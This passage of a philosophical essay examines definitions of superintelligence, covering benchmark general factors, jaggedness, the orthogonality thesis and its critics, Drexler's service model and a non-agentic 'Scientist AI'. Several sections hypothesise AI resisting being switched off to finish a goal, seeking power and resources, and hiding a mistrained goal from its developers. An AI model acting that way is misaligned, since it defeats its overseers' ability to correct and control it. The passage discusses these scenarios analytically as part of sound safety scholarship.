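Researchers have looked for a similar factor in AI by treating language models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests, with varying results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an analysis of 29 models that produced several factors, the largest of which accounted for 33% of the shared variation. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with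 Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also finds a single general factor, along with smaller links between tests of similar content.

Krakauer's own analysis gives the highest figure. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. This is partly because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed that trend over time, the share fell to 77%. The average correlation between benchmarks was then 0.71, for which the formula also gives 77%. That is still higher than the usual human figure, although short batteries tend to produce higher shares than long ones.

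In Krakauer's paper, the general factor fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released over the next six months. He attributes the fall to companies starting to specialize their models. But each figure comes from only seven models, and his statistical checks didn't confirm a second factor, so the result is only suggestive.

Krakauer also argues that abilities trade off against each other beneath the general factor, because most of the correlations that remain after he subtracts it are negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this effect. His general factor is almost a plain average of the five benchmarks, and no model can score above its own average on all of them. With five benchmarks, that alone makes the average remaining correlation about −0.25. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Models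 that are unusually good at competition mathematics for their overall level also tend to be unusually good at graduate-level science, and the same is true of school arithmetic and writing code.

So for current language models, one number is a fair summary of results on standard text benchmarks, which helps explain why the Epoch index works as well as it does. But a general factor covers only the abilities tested. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor among 156 models on ten benchmarks, then gave ten models tests that psychologists use to study specific abilities. One test requires finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes needlessly. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it received only images of the boxes, and 0.99 when it also received a text description of the same situation. The format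 made no clear difference for the eleven people who took the test. The general factor did not reveal this gap in GPT-5's performance, though newer models process images better than the ones tested.

### Breadth without a general trait

If the general factor is only a summary, perhaps we can measure breadth without looking for an underlying intelligence, as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) recommend in *On the Measure of a Model*. They separate three assumptions that researchers often make together: that a system should do well across many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks shows how intelligent it is, and that intelligence is a real trait that explains its success. They keep only the first, and define a system's generality as its average performance over a range of tasks, weighted by the probability of each task.

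They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains a robot for all three games. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and ends up with a robot that can't play polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", but no single trait can meet the games' incompatible demands. The story makes the position clear, but it assumes that the third robot must fail, when people disagree about whether one trait could serve many tasks.

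Dhar and colleagues are right that a system can have breadth without a single trait behind it. But someone still has to choose the probability of each task, and these probabilities act as weights. For example, if polo is given a low probability, a robot that can't play it scores only slightly lower.

An average can hide important differences, since one system might fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. One proposal therefore adds a measure of how widely a system's successes are spread over levels of difficulty, and counts a narrower spread as more general. On its own, this measure gives the odd result that a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is eight times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 4. The measure may show how regular a system's successes are, but we would need another number for how difficult a task it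 can solve.

Even if general capacity isn't a single trait, a system can have many separate abilities, like those that Zhou and colleagues estimated. "Capacity" in the definition of superintelligence could therefore refer to many capacities at once.

### Spikes and floors

A profile of separate capacities also lets us measure how uneven a system is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use "jagged" for a system whose strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human pattern. For each task they calculate

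z = (system's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z of 2 means the system is two standard deviations above the average person, or the average expert if the comparison is with experts. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a system's z values across tasks, so a system that is better than people by the same margin on every task has an index of 0.

Morris and colleagues present results from two tests only as an illustration of the method, and two tests are far too few to describe a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z of 1.99 on a mathematics competition and −1.02 on the visual puzzles of the first ARC version, for a jaggedness of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had 2.29 and 0.47, for a jaggedness of 0.91. It was better at both tasks, and less jagged because its visual reasoning had improved more than its mathematics.

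One proposal is to treat any z-score above a limit such as 3 as equal to the limit, so that extreme values don't swamp the rest. This is sensible for today's models but would hide large differences between a superintelligence's abilities. A machine 4 standard deviations above people at law and 40 above at mathematics would get an index of 0, as if it were equally far above people at both.

The same paper describes general intelligence as a floor, a level of ability above which particular strengths rise as spikes. If the floor is the lowest score, then in the earlier example the machine with 9, 9 and 2 has a floor of 2, and the adviser has a floor of 6. This measure needs no weights, although someone still has to choose the abilities and put them on comparable scales. A machine whose floor is far above the human level dominates people, so requiring such a floor gives the strict version of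 Bostrom's definition, with "all" in place of "virtually all". Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that a superintelligence might teach itself whatever it was bad at, as the apprentice could, and end up with a smooth profile.

The abilities of current systems are very uneven. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported results on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Claude Fable 5.2 failed to answer these questions correctly in 6.6%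 of attempts.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group differ only in details. The table gives the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, so it has to be right 16 times.

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
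| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.0% | 52.2% | 9.2% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46.5% | 17.2% | 5.7% | 4.1% |

The two small models at the bottom can't be ranked without weights, because Flash-Lite is ahead in mathematics and Luna in everything else. But GPT-6.2 Astra came first or joint first among all 18 models in every column. So dominance does occur among real systems, at least over four broad categories, though some of Astra's leads are within the margin of error. With more categories, other models would have more chances to lead in at least one.

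People and models also did badly on different types of question. Across 19 types, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. This is good evidence for strange intelligence, though the exam's design exaggerates the difference because Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions to make models fail.

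The results are weaker evidence that the best models are less capable than people. Individual people, working without tools, got 90.8% of the final exam's original questions right, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only those that at least three people out of four could answer. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of all the exam's questions right on a single try. People also answered only one question from each group of four. If they made mistakes independently at the same rate, they would get all four right only about 68% of the time. The models' mistakes shock us more than our own partly because we are less used to them.

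### A capacity that amplifies itself

An intelligence explosion might be possible even if no single scale of intelligence exists. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) first sets out Good's argument as though we could measure intelligence, then replaces that assumption with two weaker ones. The first is that some capacity is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. The second is that this capacity correlates with others we care about. If both are true and nothing gets in the way, the first capacity will grow explosively and the others will grow with it. Skill at designing AI is an obvious candidate for the first capacity, and skill at medical research could be one of the others.

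This answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel well as far as the intelligence explosion is concerned. There we need a scale for only one capacity, so we don't have to weigh skill at mathematics against skill at comforting the bereaved. We could measure skill at AI design, for example, by how long a machine takes to produce a given improvement.

Both assumptions can be disputed, however. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that predictions of an explosion, including Chalmers's, rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Suppose each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10% better at design. After 50 generations, the machines will be about 117 times as good as the first. But if improvements get harder to find, so that each percentage gain after the first is half the previous one, the machines will never be more than 22% better than the first. Giving up the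 single scale doesn't help us decide which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

The correlation with other capacities is also less reliable than it looks. Krakauer and others found strong correlations between the abilities of language models, but companies had trained those models to be good at many things. Improving one ability need not improve another that is correlated with it, just as gaining weight doesn't make people taller even though tall people tend to weigh more. A machine that worked only on making its successors better at designing AI might make them brilliant at that but no better at medicine. The correlation would be more likely to hold if the machines improved by learning faster, like the apprentice, because faster learning helps with almost any subject.

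If Chalmers is right, a machine that was superb at designing AI but mediocre at law and cooking could also start an intelligence explosion before any machine met Bostrom's definition. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest watching for spikes in ability at coding and AI research, because a high average or minimum across tasks might come too late to serve as a warning.

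## Whether the definition needs goals

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers only abilities, and we could know everything a machine can do without knowing what it would try to do. Some critics think leaving out goals is a mistake, because they expect that any machine with enough intelligence would also have sensible goals.

People often conflate three claims about intelligence and goals. The weakest is that we measure a system's intelligence by how well it achieves goals that someone gives it, as when programmers set a chess program to win. A stronger claim is that an intelligent system must have goals of its own and pursue them unprompted. The strongest is that a sufficiently intelligent system would examine its goals and drop the foolish ones. None of these claims implies the others. We can grade a translation program on our sentences even though it has no goals of its own, and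 a miser can pursue money brilliantly all his life without asking what it is for.

| Definition | Do we measure success at supplied goals? | Must the system have its own goals? | Would it revise them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's | Yes, as rewards | No | No |
| Chollet's | Yes, as tasks people choose | No | No |
| Yudkowsky's | No, success at what the system prefers | Yes | No |
| Chen's | No, how far it benefits from its predictions | Perhaps, since something must count as a benefit | No |
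| Bostrom's (2014) | Mostly, since people set most tasks | No | Not necessarily, though it could probably reason about them |
| Bostrom's (1998) | Mostly | No | Perhaps, since it must have wisdom |

The Legg-Hutter measure is the furthest from the boldest claim, because AIXI, which gets the highest possible score on it, cannot revise the rewards it works for.

Bostrom's 1998 definition comes closest to including a requirement about goals, because it lists general wisdom among the fields in which a superintelligence excels. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defines intelligence as the ability to optimize for a given goal, and wisdom as the ability to judge whether the goal deserves the effort. If wisdom means choosing one's own aims well, a superintelligence of the 1998 kind wouldn't devote itself to something pointless. If it only means giving wise advice, the superintelligence still might, just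 as a good marriage counselor can ruin her own marriage. Bostrom's 2014 definition doesn't mention wisdom, which fits better with what he had written about goals by then.

### Any intelligence with any goal

Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. For example, a superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to maximize the number of paperclips.

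"Nearly" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible. Bostrom doesn't infer that we could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal we liked, and he expects a goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than human values.

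Bostrom uses "intelligence" here to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. On a Monday, the man would rather have agony the next day than a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be superb at planning and therefore highly intelligent in this sense. Bostrom prefers this sense because it is the most useful for predicting what a system would do. A machine that planned superbly for an absurd goal would be powerful whether or not it counted as rational.

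In this sense of "intelligence", the thesis is close to true by definition, because skill at finding means doesn't determine which ends to seek. This doesn't settle whether the thesis holds for an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest, since ethics is one of those domains.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon argue that people who warn about superintelligence rely on both meanings at once. They reconstruct the standard warning as an argument with two premises:

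1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they wouldn't be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI puts the existence of humanity at risk.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The premise about control needs general intelligence, meaning more of the kind humans have. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but it isn't dangerous because it can't consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that it needs electricity, or that its opponent has weaknesses outside the game.

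Müller and Cannon call what an agent treats as relevant its frame, and compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Only an intelligence like the general's could escape our control.

The premise about goals, however, depends on instrumental intelligence, which is the skill of finding means to whatever goal one is given, as a soldier does. People have general intelligence, and they question their goals. Someone brought up to count sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. We should expect a mind far better than ours to be able to question its goals too.

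If the premises use different meanings of "intelligence", the conclusion doesn't follow, and if they use the same one, Müller and Cannon think one premise is false. They add that treating instrumental intelligence as part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the second premise would then be true only of that part.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with a vastly improved AlphaGo. On the standard argument, this machine could realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it couldn't realize that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out what is relevant would be unable to have that thought, and they call the limit arbitrary.

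The line is less arbitrary than they suggest. Being turned off affects how many games the machine wins, so a machine whose only goal is to win has a reason to consider it. Whether winning matters doesn't affect how many games it wins, so the machine might come across that question but wouldn't need the answer for anything it was trying to do.

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is to hold that no goal is better than any other, so reflecting on goals can't reveal a better one. They say anyone who assumes this should state and defend it. The second is to suppose that the machine sees what is right but isn't moved by it. They accept that this may be possible but think it needs a good deal of support, which later writers have tried to provide.

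### How a machine might keep an absurd goal

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies to Müller and Cannon by asking what a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would do about its own goal. They had listed four ways it might keep making paperclips and considered all four contrary to how people behave.

Häggström says a machine that couldn't reflect on its goals wouldn't be a superintelligence. He thinks it makes no sense for a machine to adopt a new goal and not act on it, because he takes a machine's goal to be whatever it acts to achieve. A machine might also be able to reflect on its goals but never do so. He expects it to think about its instrumental goals all the time, but considers it an open question how often it would think about its final goal.

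His main argument is about the remaining possibility, that the machine would reflect on its goal and keep it. Suppose it considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to compare the two. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips, and by that measure switching would almost always be a mistake.

There are exceptions, because an agent can sometimes serve its current goal by adopting a new one. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that captures the paperclip maximizer and gives it a choice. If the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. If it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip within reach. The maximizer would then change its goal because doing so would leave more paperclips. Bostrom had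 mentioned less violent cases, such as an agent that adopts keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal" from the start, rather than simply to make paperclips.

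He concludes that all intelligence is instrumental, so both premises can use the same meaning. He answers the charge that the line is arbitrary by distinguishing the ability to consider a thought from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything we can, but greater intelligence makes some conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, harder to reach because they are false. For a machine that cares only about Go, he says, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone would leave the number of wins the same, it is false that doing so has negative utility, and the machine's intelligence would keep it from believing that it does.

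Häggström sees one serious threat to his case, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. If all of this is true, the paperclip maximizer would give up its goal. He doubts that it is, but he can't rule it out, so he concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even a moral machine might replace us with matter that feels more pleasure per kilogram, if pleasure were all that mattered morally.

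### What survives of Häggström's reply

The argument about comparing goals shows that a superintelligence could keep an absurd goal. A machine with a fixed final goal could think about it for centuries without finding a reason, by its own standard, to give it up. But the argument assumes the machine has such a goal, and Häggström admits that this makes his answer to Lindenfors somewhat circular. People mostly have a jumble of inclinations, and when these conflict they have to decide which to keep. A machine with a similar jumble might change a great deal as it thought. So he hasn't shown that a superintelligence would rarely change its goals, only that it might keep them.

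Häggström is a little hasty in ruling out a machine that can't reflect on its goals. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" permits some gaps, and ethics could be one of them. That gap would help Häggström's side, since it gives a superintelligence another way to have a terrible goal.

The argument about green cheese fails. A machine that understands English would know that people who call killing everyone bad aren't talking about Go, and it could agree that killing everyone is bad in their sense. But Häggström doesn't need the argument, because the machine could agree and still pursue its goal. It is enough for him that every part of general intelligence, including moral reasoning, can serve a bad goal, even if not all intelligence is instrumental. A con man, for example, uses his understanding of honesty to seem honest. Both premises can then refer to general intelligence, so Müller and Cannon's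 objection no longer works against the claim that superintelligence could be dangerous.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends the orthogonality thesis by appealing to this gap between understanding and motive. He points out that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in doing what they recommend.

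The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, and he infers that a machine with high general intelligence might naturally become responsive to moral considerations. Dung replies that Railton's argument concerns abilities, not goals. This seems to dismiss the argument too quickly, because being responsive to someone's pain could include wanting to stop it. But Railton's hypothesis is about how minds usually develop, and it doesn't rule out exceptions.

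Dung then considers moral internalism, which in its strong form holds that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being motivated to do it. If moral truths exist and a superintelligence would know them, internalism seems to guarantee that it would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that moral truths exist, and 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism.

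His answer uses the example of an amoralist, such as a professor who teaches ethics expertly and feels no pull to behave well. Strong internalists accept that such people could exist but deny that the professor makes sincere moral judgments, because they think a sincere moral judgment must motivate the person who makes it. They would have to say the same of a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Dung remarks that "this is not comforting". Even if the machine lacks this kind of judgment, it could still pass any exam in ethics, so the internalists' point makes little difference to whether it is a superintelligence.

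Dung says that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a system needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, is evidence against such a need. Developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, however silly, and some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever because it earned them points. It is less clear whether just any reward could produce the ability to solve a wide range of real problems. It is also unclear what final goal a system trained in some other way would have.

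*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports the kind of link Dung is looking for. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in, and it calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic. This is plausible for animals, but a language model can learn a lot of chemistry by predicting text, and it has no survival needs. A learner may need some standard of what is worth learning, but its developers can supply one, and that standard needn't have anything to do with morality.

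### Fodor's three notions

Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2018, had already accused Bostrom of switching between meanings. He finds three notions of intelligence in the 2014 book. One is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Another is a single quantity of mental power, somewhat like IQ. The last is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, he estimates how likely each notion makes four things that he thinks Bostrom's argument needs:

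| Outcome | Broad human abilities | A single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the "superpowers", such as hacking and persuasion | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| No change of goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

Fodor thinks the argument fails because no notion makes all four likely. He acknowledges that his estimates are subjective, and most replies in the comments dispute the estimates for broad human abilities.

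Fodor thinks very rapid self-improvement requires a single quantity that grows in proportion to itself. One commenter replied that several abilities could reinforce one another. Suppose a machine scores 100 for programming and 100 for research, and each score rises every year by a tenth of the other. After ten years, both are about 259, the same as if a single score had grown by 10% a year. Fodor answered that abilities could also hold one another back. That is true, but it makes very rapid self-improvement uncertain rather than highly unlikely.

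Fodor finds it extremely unlikely that an agent able to ponder moral dilemmas and interpret poetry would insist that only paperclips matter. One commenter mentioned high-functioning sociopaths, who may have most human abilities but very unusual attitudes to other people. Another imagined a paperclip maximizer that answers moral questions by running fast simulations of clever people and passing on their answers. Fodor objected that the simulated people would be separate agents, so the maximizer wouldn't have their abilities and might struggle to control them. The point about control is reasonable, but Bostrom allows a superintelligence to have many parts, so the simulated people could count as parts of the maximizer.

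Fodor also conceded that such an agent might end up with goals opposed to human values, and that he finds only extremely narrow goals implausible. This concession matters more than the dispute about paperclips, because a machine devoted to a grand project, such as solving every mystery of physics, could be just as dangerous if it needed our planet for the equipment.

### Services without an agent

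The debate so far has been about an agent with a final goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI could reach a superintelligent level without one. He describes a large pool of AI services, each of which does a task for a client, such as translating a book or designing an aircraft. One of these services develops new services, so the pool can produce one for a problem that no existing service can handle. Drexler considers this general intelligence because the pool can keep acquiring new abilities, even though no single system in it has to be able to do everything.

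Translation is his main example. A perfect translator would have to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, because people write about all of them. Yet Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is working on. Greater intelligence would improve the translation without giving the system a reason to do anything else afterwards.

Drexler uses this to limit another of Bostrom's claims, the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including survival and resources. Around 1990, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave the example of a machine that wanted to play the best possible game of chess and might convert everything it could obtain into chess-playing machinery. Drexler points out that the thesis applies only to goals without limits on their scope or duration. A system that has to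 translate one sentence quickly would waste time by acquiring a power station. The orthogonality thesis itself implies that any level of intelligence can go with a small goal as well as a vast one.

He also complains that the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert for what she can do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, we would still consider her brilliant. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system with rewards and then releasing a fixed version that receives none, so a system can acquire its skill through rewards without seeking them.

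Whether Drexler's pool would be a superintelligence depends on how we read "intellect" in Bostrom's definition. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community in 1998, and a pool of separate services might be more like those than like a mind. Drexler himself says we shouldn't equate the pool with superintelligence as people usually imagine it. But it would be odd for the definition to exclude something that could do everything a superintelligence could, just because nothing in it resembled a single mind. If any system that can answer as a single unit counts as an intellect, however it is organized, the pool qualifies without having a final goal.

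### A machine that only explains

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different way to get great ability without an agent. Their "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories to explain the available data and an inference machine that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Its developers would train it to explain and predict, not to bring about any outcome.

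Such a system could still help choose experiments. Suppose it considers two theories of a disease equally likely. In one experiment, a positive result has a 90% chance under one theory and 10% under the other. In a second, a positive result has a 50% chance under both. The first experiment would remove about half of the uncertainty on average (0.53 of 1 bit), and the second would remove none. Choosing between the experiments only requires a calculation from these predictions, so the system doesn't have to care which theory is true or whether anyone finds a cure.

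But predictions can influence events. A forecast that a candidate will lose may persuade her supporters to stay home. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no influence. They also propose using the system as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's planned action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

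*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops this design and warns that training a system to achieve results through its outputs can give it goals nobody specified. Its predictor learns from statements labeled to distinguish facts from things people have merely said. If a politician writes that she must win at any cost, the predictor treats her statement as something to explain, not as an aim to adopt.

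### Long problems and subgoals

Bengio and colleagues concede that many of the tasks people do would require agency. Running a failing shop, for example, involves paying suppliers as well as forecasting next month's sales. If the domains of interest in Bostrom's definition include running things, Scientist AI by itself doesn't meet that definition.

One could reply that running a shop comes down to answering a long series of questions, such as what to order and whom to hire, and that the predictor could answer them while a person carried out the answers. But then the person and the predictor together pursue the goal of saving the shop. A short program could replace the person by repeatedly asking which action would most probably keep the shop open, and then taking it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that its guarantees don't prevent people from using the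 predictor as part of an agent.

Problems that involve only thinking also require subgoals if they are long enough. A mathematician who wants to prove a hard theorem usually tries to prove some smaller results first. When one of them turns out to be false, she looks for another that would also help prove the theorem, and she can do this only if she keeps the theorem in mind. A machine that solved such problems would have to do something similar. The search for a cure is even more demanding, because it may involve years of failed trials and changes of plan.

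This is a good argument that broad capacity requires pursuing goals in some form, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence must have lasting goals of its own. A program can stop when it has found its proof, just as a chess program stops at checkmate, and it doesn't need a further goal of finding more proofs to find that one.

The distinction is harder to maintain for projects that last for years. Drexler would break them into short tasks and leave the strategy to people. He expects people to keep control of strategy because strategic decisions are important, and rarely so urgent that people have no time to judge a machine's advice. That may be true of a government planning its defenses, but it is less convincing for a company whose rivals have stopped checking the advice they get from machines.

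Suppose the company hands over a ten-year drug program to a machine. The machine can't achieve this goal if someone switches it off in the third year, so it has an instrumental reason to avoid being switched off, whether we say the goal is its own or the company's. Drexler accepts that people will want systems that plan and act in the world, and that some of these could be dangerous. His example is a system with internet access and the task of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet against the stock market and then crash a power grid.

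### What a superintelligence could do and what it would do

Bostrom was right to leave goals out of his definition of superintelligence. Two machines could have identical abilities even if one answers questions and then stops, while the other has the goal of getting as many paperclips as possible and answers questions only as long as that helps. If the definition included a requirement about goals, at least one of these machines might not count as a superintelligence, although it could do everything the other could.

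We can't predict what a superintelligence would do without considering its goals. A machine that can design a deadly virus better than any biologist won't necessarily design one. Bostrom suggests three ways to make predictions about a superintelligent agent. We might know which goal its designers intended and have reason to think they succeeded. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it might have kept some human motives. If we can't infer its goals in either of these ways, we can still ask which means would be useful for almost any goal. This last method still requires the machine to have a final goal that concerns the future, which a system that only translates sentences doesn't have.

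*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a suitably modest conclusion from the orthogonality thesis. If agents with most possible final goals would seek power, then before we deploy a very capable agent, we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't. This falls well short of predicting that it will, because developers don't pick goals at random from all possible goals.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more skeptical that advanced systems would pursue badly mistaken goals. A standard example is a simple system that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they open. The paper points out that any current language model can explain why this is a mistake, and says we can't assume that a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of instructions.

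This is a good objection to stories in which a superintelligence destroys the world because it misunderstood a request, but it doesn't rule out a machine that understands the request perfectly and has a different goal. Understanding may still help, depending on how a machine gets its goals. If developers succeed in training it to do what people mean, better understanding makes it less likely to do something people would hate. If they accidentally train it to pursue something else, better understanding will mainly help it hide this from them.

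## Whether the definition needs a model of the world

Bostrom's definition doesn't require understanding or goals. It requires a superintelligence to do much better than people, but not to have a world model to predict the results of its actions. Critics object that a machine could therefore qualify by storing good responses to a vast number of situations it doesn't understand, as the printed sheet stores the answers to 500 multiplications.

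### Success without understanding

Many people suspect that language models work like this. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether these models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, or have developed world models from text.

LeCun, a proponent of superhuman adaptable intelligence, is close to the first view. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he says that language models accumulate and retrieve facts, and that they seem smarter over time because they become more familiar with the kinds of questions people ask. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his claim that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions.

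LeCun supports his view with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in that time the optic nerves have carried roughly 10^14 bytes to the brain. The text used to train a large language model contains about as much data and would take a person some 400,000 years to read. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI. But the number of bytes can't be what matters most, because people born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn how the world works.

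LeCun's view doesn't support the objection to Bostrom's definition. He expects language models to fail at planning and everyday common sense because they lack world models, and Storyboard18 reports that he considers them a dead end for reaching superintelligence. If he is right, a machine without a world model would never do well enough to meet the definition, so the definition wouldn't need to mention one. The objection assumes the opposite, that a machine could perform superbly without a world model.

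The roboticist Rodney Brooks accepted something close to that assumption. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he proposed that the world is its own best model. A robot that turns whenever it senses a wall doesn't need a map, because it can keep checking where the walls are. Brooks thought all intelligent behavior could come from such loops of sensing and acting.

### A theorem about general agents

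In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) try to settle the question with a proof. They consider an environment with a finite number of states. In each state the agent can choose between at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always knows which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities. Estimates for single steps are enough, because we can chain them to predict the results of a longer series of actions.

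The simplest goal is to reach some state. A longer goal consists of several subgoals in a fixed order, and a goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest series.

The failure rate, d, measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to achieve it at least 72% of the time.

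Suppose an agent keeps its failure rate to d or less on every goal up to depth n, where n is more than 1. According to Theorem 1, we can then calculate an estimate of every P from the agent's choices alone, with

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)))

The table gives this maximum error for a few cases.

| | n = 2 | n = 50 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0.5, d = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| P = 0.5, d = 0.9 | 2.24 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
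| P = 0.01, d = 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

The guarantee is useless at depth 2, where it allows an error of 0.75, because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. It improves as the goals get deeper. In the middle row, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at depth 500 we can still estimate P from its choices to within 0.10.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01 and the agent can handle goals with 50 subgoals, the maximum error is twice the probability, so the agent might never have learned that the event can happen. To bring the error down to a tenth of the probability, the agent would have to handle goals with about 22,000 subgoals. This matters because people would want a superintelligence to foresee rare disasters, such as a dam failing.

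### How choices reveal probabilities

In the proof, we give the agent goals with two alternatives and observe which one it picks. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens 30% of the time. We don't know this figure, and we can't look inside the robot. We have it press either a green button or a red one, then push the door ten times. If it pressed green, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and if it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The robot can't change how stiff the door is, so the best it can do is pick the likelier alternative.

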